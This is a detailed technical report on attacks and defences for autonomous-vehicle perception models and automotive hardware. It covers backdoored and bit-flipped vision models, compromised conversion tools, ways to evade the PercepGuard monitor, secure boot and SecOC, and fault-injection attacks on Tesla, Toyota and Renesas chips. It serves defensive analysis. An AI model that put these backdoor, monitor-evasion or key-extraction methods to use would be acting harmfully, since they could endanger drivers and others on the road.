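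Researchers judge a backdoor by its success rate on images with the trigger and by the model's accuracy on images without it, called clean accuracy. An effective backdoor scores high on both, so high clean accuracy is no evidence that a model is safe. Testers also can't try every trigger, because even a 20-by-20 grid of black or white squares has 2^400 possible patterns, or about 10^120.

*Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025), a review of 237 papers, lists poisoned data and backdoors among the threats to a model's data and training stages, before the model reaches a vehicle. It also notes that autonomous systems widely use general-purpose vision models, including ResNet50, and inherit their weaknesses. A carmaker that adapts an outside model therefore has to trust whoever trained it and whoever collected and labelled the images.

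Attackers can also add a backdoor after training. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, added one by flipping bits in memory. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* reports a later method that flips only one bit and leaves normal performance intact. A network altered this way would pass an accuracy test even if it were tested while running in the car.

### Compromised tools

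Several tools usually process a trained network before it runs in a car. One may convert the weights to 8-bit integers and merge some layers, another may compile the result for the car's accelerator chip, and a loader places it in memory. Any of these tools could change the network's behaviour.

A quantised network stores each weight as an integer to be multiplied by a scale, and many weights can share one scale. With a scale of 0.002, a stored 50 means 0.1. If a compromised converter writes the scale as 0.02, the same 50 means 1.0, and every other weight that uses this scale also becomes ten times larger. A compromised loader could do damage without changing the weights, for instance by swapping "car" and "person" in the list of label names. Some model file formats can also contain code that runs when a program opens the file.

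Conversion also makes tampering harder to detect. The converted file contains different numbers from the trained one, so engineers can't just check that the two match. They could convert the model again with independently written tools and compare the two versions' outputs on the same images. Small rounding differences are normal, so the comparison would expose a tenfold change in scale but perhaps not a carefully hidden backdoor. GPUBreach has a similar effect to a compromised tool, because it leaves the weights intact and changes the library that does the calculations.

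### Could PercepGuard notice?

PercepGuard can detect a false label whatever the cause, as long as the object's track lasts several frames and still resembles the tracks of its real class, and PercepGuard itself is intact. Man and colleagues did not test it against altered models, so the following cases are inferred from how it works.

PercepGuard could catch a change to the detector's weights in memory if the detector still draws sensible boxes but mislabels them. A badly damaged detector may draw no boxes, or boxes that jump around too much to form a track, leaving PercepGuard nothing to check. PercepGuard also could not check openpilot's network directly, because its main outputs are lane positions, the state of the vehicle ahead and a planned path, rather than labelled boxes.

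If a backdoor's trigger changes only a truck's label, the truck still moves like a truck, and PercepGuard has a good chance of detecting the mismatch. An attacker who knows about PercepGuard could also train the backdoor to distort the bounding boxes, much as the adaptive patches did. A backdoor that makes the truck disappear would leave no track for PercepGuard to check.

A compromised tool that swapped label names would cause an alarm for almost every car and pedestrian, so engineers would probably notice before the vehicle was sold. One that made the detector miss certain objects would cause no alarms.

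PercepGuard is a neural network, so it has the same weaknesses as the perception model. If one compromised tool converts both networks, or one supplier trains both, an attacker could make both produce matching errors.

### Which countermeasures help?

| Countermeasure | Weights changed in memory | Backdoor planted before signing | Compromised tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | No | No | Only if the tool changes the file after signing |
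| Periodic hashing | Yes, at the next check | No | Only if the change comes after the reference hash |
| Error correction | Most isolated flips | No | No |
| Provenance records | No | Help to trace the source | Help to trace the source |
| Second model | If it is unaffected | If its training was separate | If its tools were different |

Signed weights are most useful against changes made in storage or during an update. *A Deep Neural Network Attack Simulation against Data Storage of Autonomous Vehicles* examines this kind of tampering with a network's parameters. The vehicle normally checks the signature when it loads the file, so it would not detect a bit that flips later.

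After the model is loaded, periodic hashing repeatedly computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the weights in memory and compares it with a stored value. ResNet50 takes up 47 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so a processor that hashes one gigabyte per second would need 47 milliseconds. That is longer than one frame at 30 frames per second but short enough to repeat every second. In the openpilot simulations, hazards took about 3.6 seconds to develop, so a check every second could often catch the change in time to prevent a hazard if the car had a clean copy of the weights or another safe response ready.

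Hashing only the weights would miss the altered library in GPUBreach, so the check must also cover the code. The high-precision numbers that CoarseHammer targets should be checked more often, which would take little computation because they make up a very small part of the network. The hashing program and its stored value must also be out of the intruder's reach. A checker on the same computer can't be relied on after an attack like GPUThor, which gives the intruder control of the whole computer.

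Error correction is worth turning on because it stops the isolated flips in GPUHammer, but it can create a new problem in a car. When the A6000 detects an error it cannot correct, it stops every program on the GPU and needs a reset. The GPUThor tests caused this about once an hour. A shutdown that means lost work on a server could leave a moving car without perception. *BARE-AI* (2026), which describes built-in monitors for AI hardware, notes that clustered flips can get past simple error correction. According to OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power for research, Nvidia now advises customers to combine error correction with other measures, including limits on which main memory the GPU can access.

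Newer hardware may help too. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips with GPUThor on the newer Nvidia cards they tested, although a better attack might still succeed. Isolating the detector's memory from other programs could also make an attack harder.

Provenance records list where the training data, the original model and the tools came from, ideally with a signature at each step. They can't show that the data was clean, since a dishonest supplier can sign poisoned images. They are most useful after someone discovers a problem, when the manufacturer needs to know which models used the bad data and which cars run them.

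A second model is the only measure in the table that could reveal a backdoor while the car is driving. If just one of the two models has the backdoor, they will disagree when the trigger appears. The models need separate weights, training data and tools. Abumandour and colleagues tested Aegis, a defence that needs only one network. It adds several outputs to the network and picks one at random for each image. CoarseHammer still reduced ResNet18's accuracy to chance in every run, after a median of six flips compared with four without Aegis, because nearly all the outputs depended on the same vulnerable numbers.

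Two separate models may share a weakness if their developers started from the same general-purpose model or public dataset. The models also need separate hardware, since resetting a shared GPU would stop both. When they disagree, the car cannot determine which one is wrong, just as when a camera and a lidar disagree.

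## How do vehicles check their own hardware and firmware?

A vehicle can use signatures and hashes to detect altered software or model weights. But an intruder might also have altered the program that does the checking. Chipmakers solve this by building some code and a key into the chip, where nobody can rewrite them. This built-in part, called the root of trust, checks the first program before running it, that program checks the next one, and so on. Engineers call this start-up sequence secure boot.

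### A chain of trust on Nvidia DRIVE

Nvidia sells DRIVE computers to carmakers, together with system software called DriveOS. The chain of trust on these computers works as follows:

1. **Fuses.** The carmaker creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key for signing software and burns a hash of the public key into the chip's fuses, which nobody can change back. On the older Xavier generation, this hash has 256 bits, according to Nvidia's *Understanding Security*, while the public key can have 3,072.
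2. **Boot ROM.** At power-on, the main processor stays off while two smaller ones run code from read-only memory. As Nvidia's *Boot ROM Core Concept* describes, they load a configuration table that includes the full public key, compute the key's hash and compare it with the fuses. An attacker could put a different key in the table, but its hash would not match. The boot ROM then uses the key to check the table and the next program.
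3. **Early loaders.** These set up the memory and, according to Nvidia's *Microboot 1 and PSC-BL1*, load and check the firmware for the graphics processor and for the small processors that manage power and security. Nvidia and the carmaker both sign the earliest loaders, as Nvidia's *DRIVE AGX Boot Flow* explains, so neither company's key is enough to approve a replacement.
4. **Hypervisor and operating systems.** The hypervisor divides the computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Nvidia's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries* lists the hypervisor, a small secure operating system and the kernel of each virtual machine among the programs that loaders check.
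5. **System files.** The Linux kernel checks these as it reads them, using a feature called dm-verity.
6. **Applications and model weights.** The carmaker adds these and has to decide how to protect them.

Checking every system file at each start would take too long. The file system in an example in Nvidia's *Linux Security Hardening* takes up about 2.8 gigabytes. A processor that hashes one gigabyte per second would need 2.8 seconds to check it. dm-verity spreads this work out by checking each block when the kernel reads it. Before release, the carmaker's tools hash every block of the file system, then hash groups of those hashes, repeating until a single root hash remains, which secure boot protects. To check a block, the kernel checks the hashes from that block up to the root and reports an error if they don't match. With the usual 4,096-byte blocks and 32-byte hashes, one block holds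 128 hashes, so 2.8 gigabytes needs only three levels of hash blocks.

Every check in the chain relies on something that the check itself cannot confirm:

| Stage | Check before use | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses and boot ROM | None | The chip's design and manufacture, and the carmaker's fuse settings |
| Early loaders | Signatures | The secrecy of the signing keys |
| Hypervisor and kernels | Signature or signed hash, and version number | Loaders without a flaw that lets an attacker skip the check |
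| System files | Hash of each block | An intact kernel, and a carmaker that has turned dm-verity on |
| Applications | Same as system files, if the carmaker stores them there | The carmaker's choice of where to store them |
| Model weights | Same as system files, if the carmaker stores them there | That choice, and everyone who trained or converted the model |

Model weights can easily end up outside the chain. The verified file system is read-only, so a carmaker that updates its model often might keep the weights in writable storage. DriveOS prevents programs in untrusted writable storage from running, but a program stored elsewhere can still read weights from it. The detector would have to check a signature on the weights before loading them. The same goes for PercepGuard's learned parameters. Nvidia expects carmakers to list their own programs, configuration files and data, and to choose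 the protection for each.

On Xavier, the carmaker has to turn on secure boot during manufacturing because a later update cannot do it. Burning the last fuse also locks the chip's debugging port. The carmaker can reopen the port on a particular chip by signing a configuration table that contains that chip's unique number. This helps engineers diagnose faults, but someone who stole the signing key could also open the port.

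Many of a car's computers are much simpler than a DRIVE. Slides by the chipmaker Qualcomm, published by GlobalPlatform (2025), a standards body for secure chips, describe very small controllers that can barely manage secure boot with a shared secret key. The slides also say that checking is limited in practice because some control units can do nothing until another has started, and drivers expect to press a button and drive off.

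### What secure boot cannot detect

Secure boot provides load-time integrity, meaning that each program, when it starts, is the one the carmaker signed. Run-time integrity means that the program and its data also stay unaltered while the car is driving. dm-verity keeps checking files after startup, but not data already in memory. Nvidia describes dm-verity as protection against "offline" tampering.

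Miller and Valasek replaced the firmware of a chip in the Jeep, a step that a signature check on that chip would have made much harder. Synacktiv instead exploited a flaw in Tesla's own tyre-sensor program, which would pass any signature check because nobody had altered it.

PCs and servers trust many signed programs, some of which have such flaws. Pagani and Vasilenko (2025), in *Signed and Dangerous*, analysed about 4,000 firmware images from major manufacturers. A typical machine trusted about 1,500 signed programs at start-up, and some trusted more than 4,000. The trusted programs included a tool with a memory flaw and 30 versions of a diagnostic program that can write directly to memory. An attacker who already controls the operating system could use either to bypass secure boot. A driving computer that accepts only software from Nvidia and one carmaker probably trusts far fewer programs,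 but each one is in its TCB for as long as the computer will run it.

DriveOS has other protections for software that is already running. It makes the kernel's code read-only in memory, places programs at random addresses that attackers can't easily predict, and can limit which files each program may open. On Thor, the newest generation, error correction for main memory is on by default, according to Nvidia (2025). This should correct isolated bit flips in a model's weights.

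Some of these protections depend on the carmaker's work or slow the system too much. A program runs without file limits unless someone has written rules for it. Nvidia's hardening guide also describes turning off Linux's defence against one attack that can leak the kernel's memory, because the defence slowed the system significantly. Nvidia's 2025 feature list nevertheless includes protection against this type of attack, so a carmaker would have to check which setting its version uses.

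Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a run-time check on a small research car. A control unit regularly hashes the perception software, including its model weights and configuration files. If the hash has changed, the car switches to a verified backup. In the experiments, the check detected tampering with the perception software. This approach addresses a problem that secure boot leaves open. A computer can refuse to run a program it finds altered at start-up, but a moving car needs a replacement at once. Both the backup and the hashing program have to be out of the intruder's reach.

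### Signed updates and old versions

A signature shows that an update is authentic, but not that it is the latest. Suppose version 7 of a loader has a flaw that version 8 fixes. Version 7 still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it and exploit the flaw.

Nvidia's *Ratcheting* describes the remedy, which is to store a minimum version number in the chip's fuses and block any software older than that. The number can be raised but never lowered. The loader checks a program's version before starting it. Some of Nvidia's programs also check their own version once running, in case an old copy has got past the loader. DriveOS 7.0 applies a similar check to the whole file system.

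A careful update combines the signature and version checks with a way back:

1. The vehicle downloads the update and checks the signature on the package.
2. It writes the new software to spare storage while the old version keeps running.
3. It restarts from the new copy, and secure boot checks each part.
4. If the new copy fails to start, the vehicle goes back to the old one. DRIVE chips can store up to four complete sets of start-up software and try another if one fails.
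5. Once the new version has proved that it works, the vehicle raises the minimum version number.

If the vehicle raised the minimum allowed version before the restart, a faulty update would leave it with no version it could run. Once the minimum has been raised after a successful restart, a carmaker that discovers a serious fault in version 8 can't reinstall version 7. It has to release the old code under a new number and remove the flaw that version 8 was meant to fix.

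Updates also have to keep software compatible across the whole car. The Qualcomm slides mention more than 50 devices that need this. If an old brake unit sends the speed in a different format from the one a new driving computer uses, both can pass every signature check and still cause an accident.

### Hardware security modules

A control unit needs a safe place to store the keys it uses in these checks. A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate core or chip that stores keys and does the cryptography itself. The main processor sends it data and receives a result, but cannot read the keys.

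The automotive industry has several standard designs for security hardware. A group of German carmakers published the Secure Hardware Extension (SHE) in 2009. EVITA, an EU-funded research project (2008 to 2011), defined three levels of hardware security module for different kinds of control unit.

| Design | Main features | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| SHE | AES-128 encryption, protected storage for a small set of keys | Simple control units |
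| EVITA light | AES-128 hardware | Sensors and actuators |
| EVITA medium | AES-128 hardware and a processor of its own | Control units that exchange data inside the car |
| EVITA full | Also has hardware for public-key signatures and hashing | Radio links to other vehicles, central gateways |

SAE J3101, a recommended practice from 2020, lists what hardware-protected security in a vehicle should be able to do, such as storing keys and checking software at start-up. It lets manufacturers choose the design.

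Secure boot with SHE differs from secure boot on a DRIVE. SHE uses a secret key to compute a code from the start-up software and compares it with a stored value. If they differ, the control unit can still start, but SHE blocks the keys that the carmaker has tied to a successful check. An altered brake unit could therefore still brake, which is safer than having no brake unit, but it could not use those keys to authenticate its messages.

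An HSM protects a key better from theft than from misuse. An intruder who takes over the main processor after start-up can't copy the key but can use the HSM to authenticate false data, because the HSM can't distinguish malicious requests from legitimate ones. How well these modules resist physical attacks in a laboratory is a separate question.

### Authenticated CAN messages

AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that develops software standards, adds the authentication that CAN lacks through Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC). A common configuration works like this:

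1. The carmaker stores the same secret key in the sending unit and in every unit that has to check its messages.
2. The sender increases a counter by one. It then uses the key to compute a 128-bit code from the message's identifier, its data and the full counter.
3. To save space, it sends only the data, the last 8 bits of the counter and 24 bits of the code.
4. The receiver works out the full counter from those 8 bits and the last value it accepted.
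5. It computes the code itself and accepts the message only if the 24 bits match.

The counter stops replays. Suppose the last accepted value was 1,023 and each message carries only the lowest 8 bits, which in this case equal 255. If the next message carries 0, the receiver reconstructs the full value as 1,024. If an attacker resends message 1,023, the receiver gets 255 again and reconstructs the next value with those lowest 8 bits, which is 1,279. The sender computed the old code from 1,023, so it almost certainly won't match the code the receiver calculates from 1,279.

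An attacker without the key can still guess. A code of n bits has 2^n possible values, so the chance that at least one of k guesses is right is

1 − (1 − 2^−n)^k

For n = 24, a single guess has a 1 in 16,777,216 chance of being right. In the table, the attacker is assumed to send 1,000 forged messages per second for an hour, which would use about a quarter of a typical bus's capacity. The last column shows how much of CAN's eight bytes is left for data after the code and an 8-bit counter.

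| Code length | Chance per guess | Chance within an hour | Space left for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 1 in 16.8 million | 19% | 4 bytes |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.08% | 3 bytes |
| 64 bits | 1 in 18 quintillion | 1 in 5 trillion | None, as the code and counter need 9 bytes |

The 19% is the chance of at least one correct guess, and each correct guess gets only one false message accepted. If the brake unit sends the speed every 10 milliseconds, the next genuine message soon corrects the false speed. To replace the speed for a tenth of a second, an attacker would need about ten correct guesses in a row, which has a chance of 2^−240. A 24-bit code is riskier for a command that takes effect after one message, such as "unlock the doors". The receiver could stop listening after too many wrong codes, but an attacker could then send wrong codes on purpose to block the genuine sender.

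The main drawback is that a 24-bit code and an 8-bit counter take up half of each eight-byte message, so a unit that used all eight bytes for data has to send twice as many messages. CAN FD, a newer version of the bus, carries up to 64 bytes per message, which leaves 55 for data even with a 64-bit code and the 8-bit counter.

SecOC would stop a foreign device on the bus from forging the speed that PercepGuard relies on. An intruder in the head unit might still be able to forge it, because the head unit often needs the speed for navigation. If the head unit has the key to check speed messages, the intruder could use the same key to create them. Some HSMs can restrict a key to checking only, which prevents this as long as the HSM itself is sound. SecOC cannot help if the intruder is in the brake unit, because that unit's false messages have valid codes.

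SecOC covers messages between control units. Nvidia lists similar functions for camera data in DriveOS 7.0, which can authenticate a camera, check the order of its messages, and report dropped or delayed frames. A carmaker still has to fit cameras that support these functions.

### Remote attestation

Secure boot stops unsigned software from starting, but it doesn't show systems outside the computer which software is running. Remote attestation provides that evidence. For example, a manufacturer's server could check it before sending a car a secret key, or a gateway could check it before passing on commands from the driving computer.

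Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, describe how this works with a trusted platform module, the standard security chip. The chip has registers that software can't set freely. It can only extend them, which means that the chip combines the old value v with a new value w and stores

u = hash(v, w)

At start-up, each program extends a register with the hash of the next program before running it. The register's final value depends on every program and on their order. A malicious program that starts later cannot restore the value that an honest start would have produced, because it would have to reverse the hash. During attestation, the other party sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the register's value, so the computer cannot reuse an old report.

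A report like this covers only start-up. If an intruder takes over the kernel later, the register stays the same and the next report still looks fine. Thomas and colleagues therefore combine the start-up record with a tool that examines the kernel while it runs. The order of the checks matters because an intruder might restore one component just before its check and alter it again afterwards. Their system slowed the computer by only about 1.3%, but that computer was a Linux machine that filters email between two networks. A driving computer runs more software and has stricter deadlines, so the slowdown could be different.

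Attestation also reveals an attack without preventing it, so someone has to decide what a car should do when its report is wrong. A server can refuse to send a key, but if a gateway cuts off the driving computer at motorway speed, another computer must be able to stop the car.

### What the rules require

Most rules on vehicle cybersecurity require manufacturers to manage risks and leave the choice of hardware to them.

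| Rule | Main requirement | Does it demand specific hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | A certified system for managing cybersecurity, and a risk assessment for each type of vehicle | No |
| UN Regulation 156 | A certified system for managing software updates | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | A process for cybersecurity engineering over a vehicle's whole life | No |
| China's GB 44495 | A management system, technical requirements and tests | It requires certain protections, but no particular chip |
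| US connected-vehicle rule | No covered products from suppliers linked to China or Russia | No, it restricts suppliers |

UN Regulation 155 applies in the European Union, Japan and other places that use the UN's vehicle approval system. It requires manufacturers to identify the risks to each type of vehicle, treat them, test the result, and watch for new attacks after the sale. An annex lists threats and protections, but mentions HSMs only as an example of how to store keys. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect updates against tampering. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This is one reason to raise the minimum version number as the last step of an update.

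Many manufacturers use the international standard ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they meet Regulation 155. The standard describes how to analyse threats and document decisions, and it explicitly does not prescribe technology. It can therefore be used for everything from a window motor to a driving computer, but this also limits what compliance shows. Ma argues that a company can meet all of the standard's process requirements and still leave the driving computer's internal messages completely exposed.

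GB 44495, which has applied to new vehicle types in China since January 2026, is more technically detailed. It requires manufacturers to protect the update system's root of trust, loader and firmware so that altered software cannot get in or cannot start normally. In practice, this calls for something like secure boot, though manufacturers can choose how to build it.

The US rule, which the Department of Commerce issued in January 2025, bans certain software for connectivity and automated driving from model year 2027, and connectivity hardware from model year 2030, if the supplier has a sufficient link to China or Russia. It does not require secure boot or any other check. It also leaves out firmware, and its hardware ban does not cover sensors such as cameras and lidars. The rule may lower the risk of a backdoor in the driving software, but it offers little protection against the hardware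 Trojans that Hallyburton and colleagues worry about.

None of these rules by itself would make PercepGuard's assumption true. They can require a manufacturer to show that it has considered an intruder in the driving computer, but the manufacturer may judge the remaining risk acceptable.

### Signatures that have to outlast the car

Cars often stay on the road for 15 years or more. Suppose a carmaker chooses a chip in 2026, sells the first car with it in 2029 and the last in 2035. If the last car lasts 15 years, the signature scheme in its boot ROM has to remain secure until 2050.

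A large enough quantum computer would break common schemes such as RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker who had one could read the public key from a car's configuration table, calculate the private key and sign altered software. The public key would be unchanged, so it would still match the hash in the fuses. The carmaker could not fix this with an update, because the boot ROM is permanent and supports only the schemes built into it. Known quantum methods would weaken the codes in SecOC much less, because those codes use shared secret keys.

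Spare keys don't solve this problem. Nvidia's *Fuse Configuration File* suggests generating 16 keys for Jetson Thor, a related computer for robots and other machines. If one leaks, the manufacturer may be able to switch to another, but if all 16 use RSA, a method that breaks RSA would compromise every key.

Concern about current cryptography has also grown since December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the two companies, they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. Those standards are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.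 Both companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

The announcement doesn't name any algorithms, so we can't conclude anything from it about the signatures in any vehicle, but it adds to the pressure to replace older schemes. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the US government's advice to speed up that transition.

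Some automotive chips already support post-quantum secure boot. DriveOS 7.0, which runs on Thor, can check all start-up software with XMSS, including the operating systems in its virtual machines. XMSS builds signatures from hashes alone, so its security doesn't depend on the mathematical problems behind RSA. A signature is roughly 2,500 bytes, compared with 384 for RSA-3072, but the extra size makes little difference to a driving computer. A greater drawback is that each XMSS key can sign only a limited number of times. The carmaker must track exactly which parts of the key it has used, because using the same part twice could allow an attacker to forge a signature.

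Other chipmakers are making the same change. NXP says it builds post-quantum cryptography into the hardware root of trust of new products, including for secure boot. Infineon is extending what it calls post-quantum readiness across two families of automotive chips, AURIX TC4x and TRAVEO T2G, according to Electronics Buzz's *Infineon Boosts Automotive MCUs with ISO/SAE 21434, CATARC, and PQC-Ready Features*. "Readiness" is a vague term, and a carmaker still has to select the new scheme before it burns the fuses. Start-up may also take too long on smaller control units. Auto-ISAC's *PQC Transition Challenges for Automotive Embedded Systems in the Software-Defined Vehicle Era* (2026) presents work involving the supplier Valeo that aims for quantum resistance with acceptable boot times over a vehicle's whole life.

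Older cars can get part of this protection because the program that installs updates can be replaced, even if the boot ROM supports only RSA or elliptic curves and can't be changed. *Post-Quantum Secure Over-the-Air Update of Automotive Systems* (2023) tested this on an NXP vehicle processor using Dilithium, the signature scheme behind one of NIST's standards. If the update program requires a Dilithium signature, an attacker who can forge RSA signatures still can't install a false update over the internet. The attacker would have to bypass the update program, or open the driving computer and write to its storage directly.

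## How well do protected chips withstand someone who has the car?

Secure boot and hardware security modules (HSMs) make it hard to take over a chip by sending it data. Someone who has the car can also attack the chip itself, for instance by disturbing its power supply. Researchers have defeated the protection on several automotive chips this way, in some cases within minutes or with tools that cost less than $100. The danger to other cars depends largely on whether they share a secret stored on the broken chip.

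### Who can hold the hardware

A data centre can lock its doors, but a carmaker hands its computers to the public. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, distinguish five attackers by their access:

| Attacker | Access |
|---|---|
| Owner | Their own car for as long as they like, and any spare units they buy |
| Workshop | Customers' cars for hours or days, with tools at hand |
| Thief or other stranger | Someone else's car for minutes or hours |
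| Analyst | A control unit of the same type, bought as a part and studied in a laboratory |
| Remote intruder | Only what software in the car can reach |

The analyst may be the hardest to stop, because they never need to touch the victim's car. Carmakers install the same control unit in many vehicles, so the analyst can buy one from a dismantled car on the parts market, and another if an experiment ruins the first. A stranger has far less freedom, since they can rarely remove a unit and put it back unnoticed.

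### How fault injection and key extraction work

In fault injection, an attacker makes a chip read or compute a wrong value by briefly lowering its supply voltage, disturbing its clock, or hitting it with an electromagnetic pulse or a laser at the right moment. Quarkslab's *Bypassing debug password protection on the RH850 family using fault injection* gives the example of a single flipped bit that turns the instruction "put 3 in register 1" into "put 3 in register 3". Register 1 keeps its old value, and the program may continue as if it had skipped the instruction.

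Such a fault does the most damage when it hits a decision that everything else depends on, such as the start-up check of the carmaker's public key against the chip's fuses. A well-timed fault can make the chip accept an attacker's key instead. Every later signature check then succeeds, because the attacker has signed the software with the matching private key.

Most faults have no effect or crash the chip, so the attacker resets it and tries again with slightly different timing. According to Breier and Hou, equipment starts at tens of dollars for voltage faults and a few hundred for electromagnetic pulses.

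An attacker who gains control of a chip can often read keys from its memory. Another method, side-channel analysis, measures the chip's power consumption or radio emissions while it uses a key. Both vary slightly with the data being processed, so the attacker can guess one byte of the key, predict the effect and compare the prediction with the measurements. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, but guessing its 16 bytes separately takes only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Breier and Hou cite a 2023 study that used side-channel analysis to recover a key for SecOC, the scheme that authenticates messages between control units.

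Safety features don't reliably prevent these attacks. Some automotive chips run the same program on two cores and compare the results, which catches random errors. Breier and Hou note that researchers have shown such chips to be vulnerable to deliberate faults, even when certified to the highest automotive safety level.

### Tesla's infotainment and Autopilot computers

*Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on Tesla's infotainment computer, whose root of trust is inside its AMD processor. A voltage fault at start-up made the processor accept a replacement root key, so the researchers could run their own software with full privileges. As a demonstration, they activated rear seat heaters that Tesla had locked in software.

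The attacker has to repeat the fault at every start, but changes to the car's settings, which a separate gateway controller stores, remain. Tesla told the team that changing the seat-heater setting has required a valid signature since a 2022 software release, so control of the infotainment computer alone is no longer enough to change it.

The team also extracted the credentials the car uses to log in to Tesla's servers, and the keys to its encrypted user data, which can include contacts, places visited and Wi-Fi passwords. No software update can fix the weakness in the processor. Hackaday's *Jailbreaking Tesla Infotainment Systems* (2023) points out that the credentials would let an owner move the car's identity to another computer without Tesla's help. That makes independent repairs easier, but the credentials no longer prove which computer is using them.

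In December 2023, the group presented an attack on the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance. *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* reports that they gained full control and extracted a key unique to that computer, which identifies it to Tesla.

In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues repeated the attack on the next generation, Hardware 4. They had to remove more components from the board but found no new protection against faults. Of 60,083 attempts on one chip, 292 succeeded, or one every six seconds at about 33 attempts per second.

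This attack goes further than the remote break-ins, because the Autopilot computer runs the perception software. An attacker who controls it could replace the detector or, in a car with PercepGuard, switch off its alarm. Kühnapfel and colleagues worked on a board in a laboratory and did not alter the behaviour of a moving car.

They could also extract the key that decrypts Tesla's neural network weights, because the key passes through the memory of one of the chip's smaller processors. The chip's root keys seem safe, since the cryptographic hardware loads them into slots that software cannot read.

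The group's later paper, *Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (2025), covers three subsystems of a connected electric car. According to Breier and Hou, voltage faults defeated two of them and an electromagnetic fault defeated the third.

### Toyota's steering unit

openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance system, steers many cars by replacing the lane-keeping camera's messages with its own. Toyota's adoption of SecOC stopped this on newer models, because openpilot did not have the keys. Hogan and Melching, in *My Car, My Keys*, set out to recover them from a power-steering unit. Hackaday's *Extracting SecOC Keys From A 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024) identifies the car as one of the first to use SecOC.

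The two researchers used voltage faults to bypass the unit's locked debugging connection and copy its firmware, with less than $10 of hardware. The unit did not use an HSM, so the message keys were in ordinary memory. However, the keys differ for each vehicle, and the ones they found worked only with the unit they had taken apart.

The researchers spent more than 250 hours analysing the firmware and found no real programming errors, but the update process had a design weakness. The steering unit would run code supplied by a workshop tool if the tool had the right key, and many different cars share that key. The researchers could therefore make the steering unit in another car reveal its own message keys over the network, without opening it.

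Newer Toyota units keep the message keys in an HSM, which generally defeats this method. In August 2026, though, a member of the openpilot community published altered steering firmware that skips the authentication check, so the steering unit accepts commands without a valid code even though the HSM still protects the key. optskug's *Toyota's Sword in Rock situation*, a status page for owners, lists reports that openpilot can now steer a 2024 RAV4 Prime and a 2026 Chinese-built Sienna. These are experiments on very few cars, and failed attempts have left some steering units difficult or impossible to recover.

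Hogan and Melching recommend secure boot on the steering unit, which should stop it from running altered firmware. They explain that control units typically don't check a signature at every start because doing so takes too long.

### Newer attacks on automotive chips

The chip in Toyota's steering unit belongs to Renesas's RH850 family, which the security company Quarkslab encounters more often than any other in the control units it audits. In March 2026, Quarkslab reported a similar attack on other RH850 chips, where a 16-byte password protects the debugging connection. The password is too long to guess, but Quarkslab made the chip accept a wrong one by causing a fault during the check.

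On a development board, a professional tool needed 88 attempts and about a minute, while a tool that costs €30 to €50 needed 7,277 attempts and about 82 minutes. Quarkslab's engineers then used the professional tool on locked control units. Once they had prepared the board, they bypassed the password within minutes on every unit they tried, and could then read and rewrite the firmware.

Some attacks don't require any changes to the circuit board. In *Fuzzy Fault Injection Attacks Against Secure Automotive Bootloaders* (2023), Pozzobon, Weiss and colleagues combined electromagnetic faults with software weaknesses to run their own code. Random fault settings succeeded in a reasonable time. Breier and Hou list the targets as gateway units from two manufacturers. Attackers are also getting better at timing their faults. Black Hat's *When Flash Reveals Its Secrets* (2026) describes a more precise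 way to find the moment of the signature check, which attackers previously had to search for across hundreds of milliseconds.

Better protection can make an attack much more expensive without preventing it. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) describes a laser attack on the RP2350, a microcontroller not designed specifically for cars. The chip stores its debugging locks redundantly, so that a single fault should not open them. But one register can override the locks while the chip is running, and laser pulses changed that register. The attack recovered a 128-bit test secret. Most car owners could not carry it out, because it needs a laser and a special microscope, but a well-equipped laboratory could.

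### Memory-bus attacks on servers

Server processors from Intel and AMD offer trusted execution environments (TEEs), or enclaves, which isolate code and data from the main operating system. The processors encrypt what enclaves store in main memory, partly so that a cloud company cannot read its customers' data. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory.

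| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Reads and changes protected data |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Extracts an attestation key within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Defeats the newest enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia |

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives the costs of the two DDR4 attacks, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* gives the time for WireTap. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

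WireTap and TEE.fail work because the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. If a program repeatedly stores a number from 0 to 15 at one address, an attacker who has learned which ciphertext stands for each number can read it without the encryption key. Battering RAM works because there is no freshness check, so an attacker can put back an old ciphertext and the processor will accept it as current.

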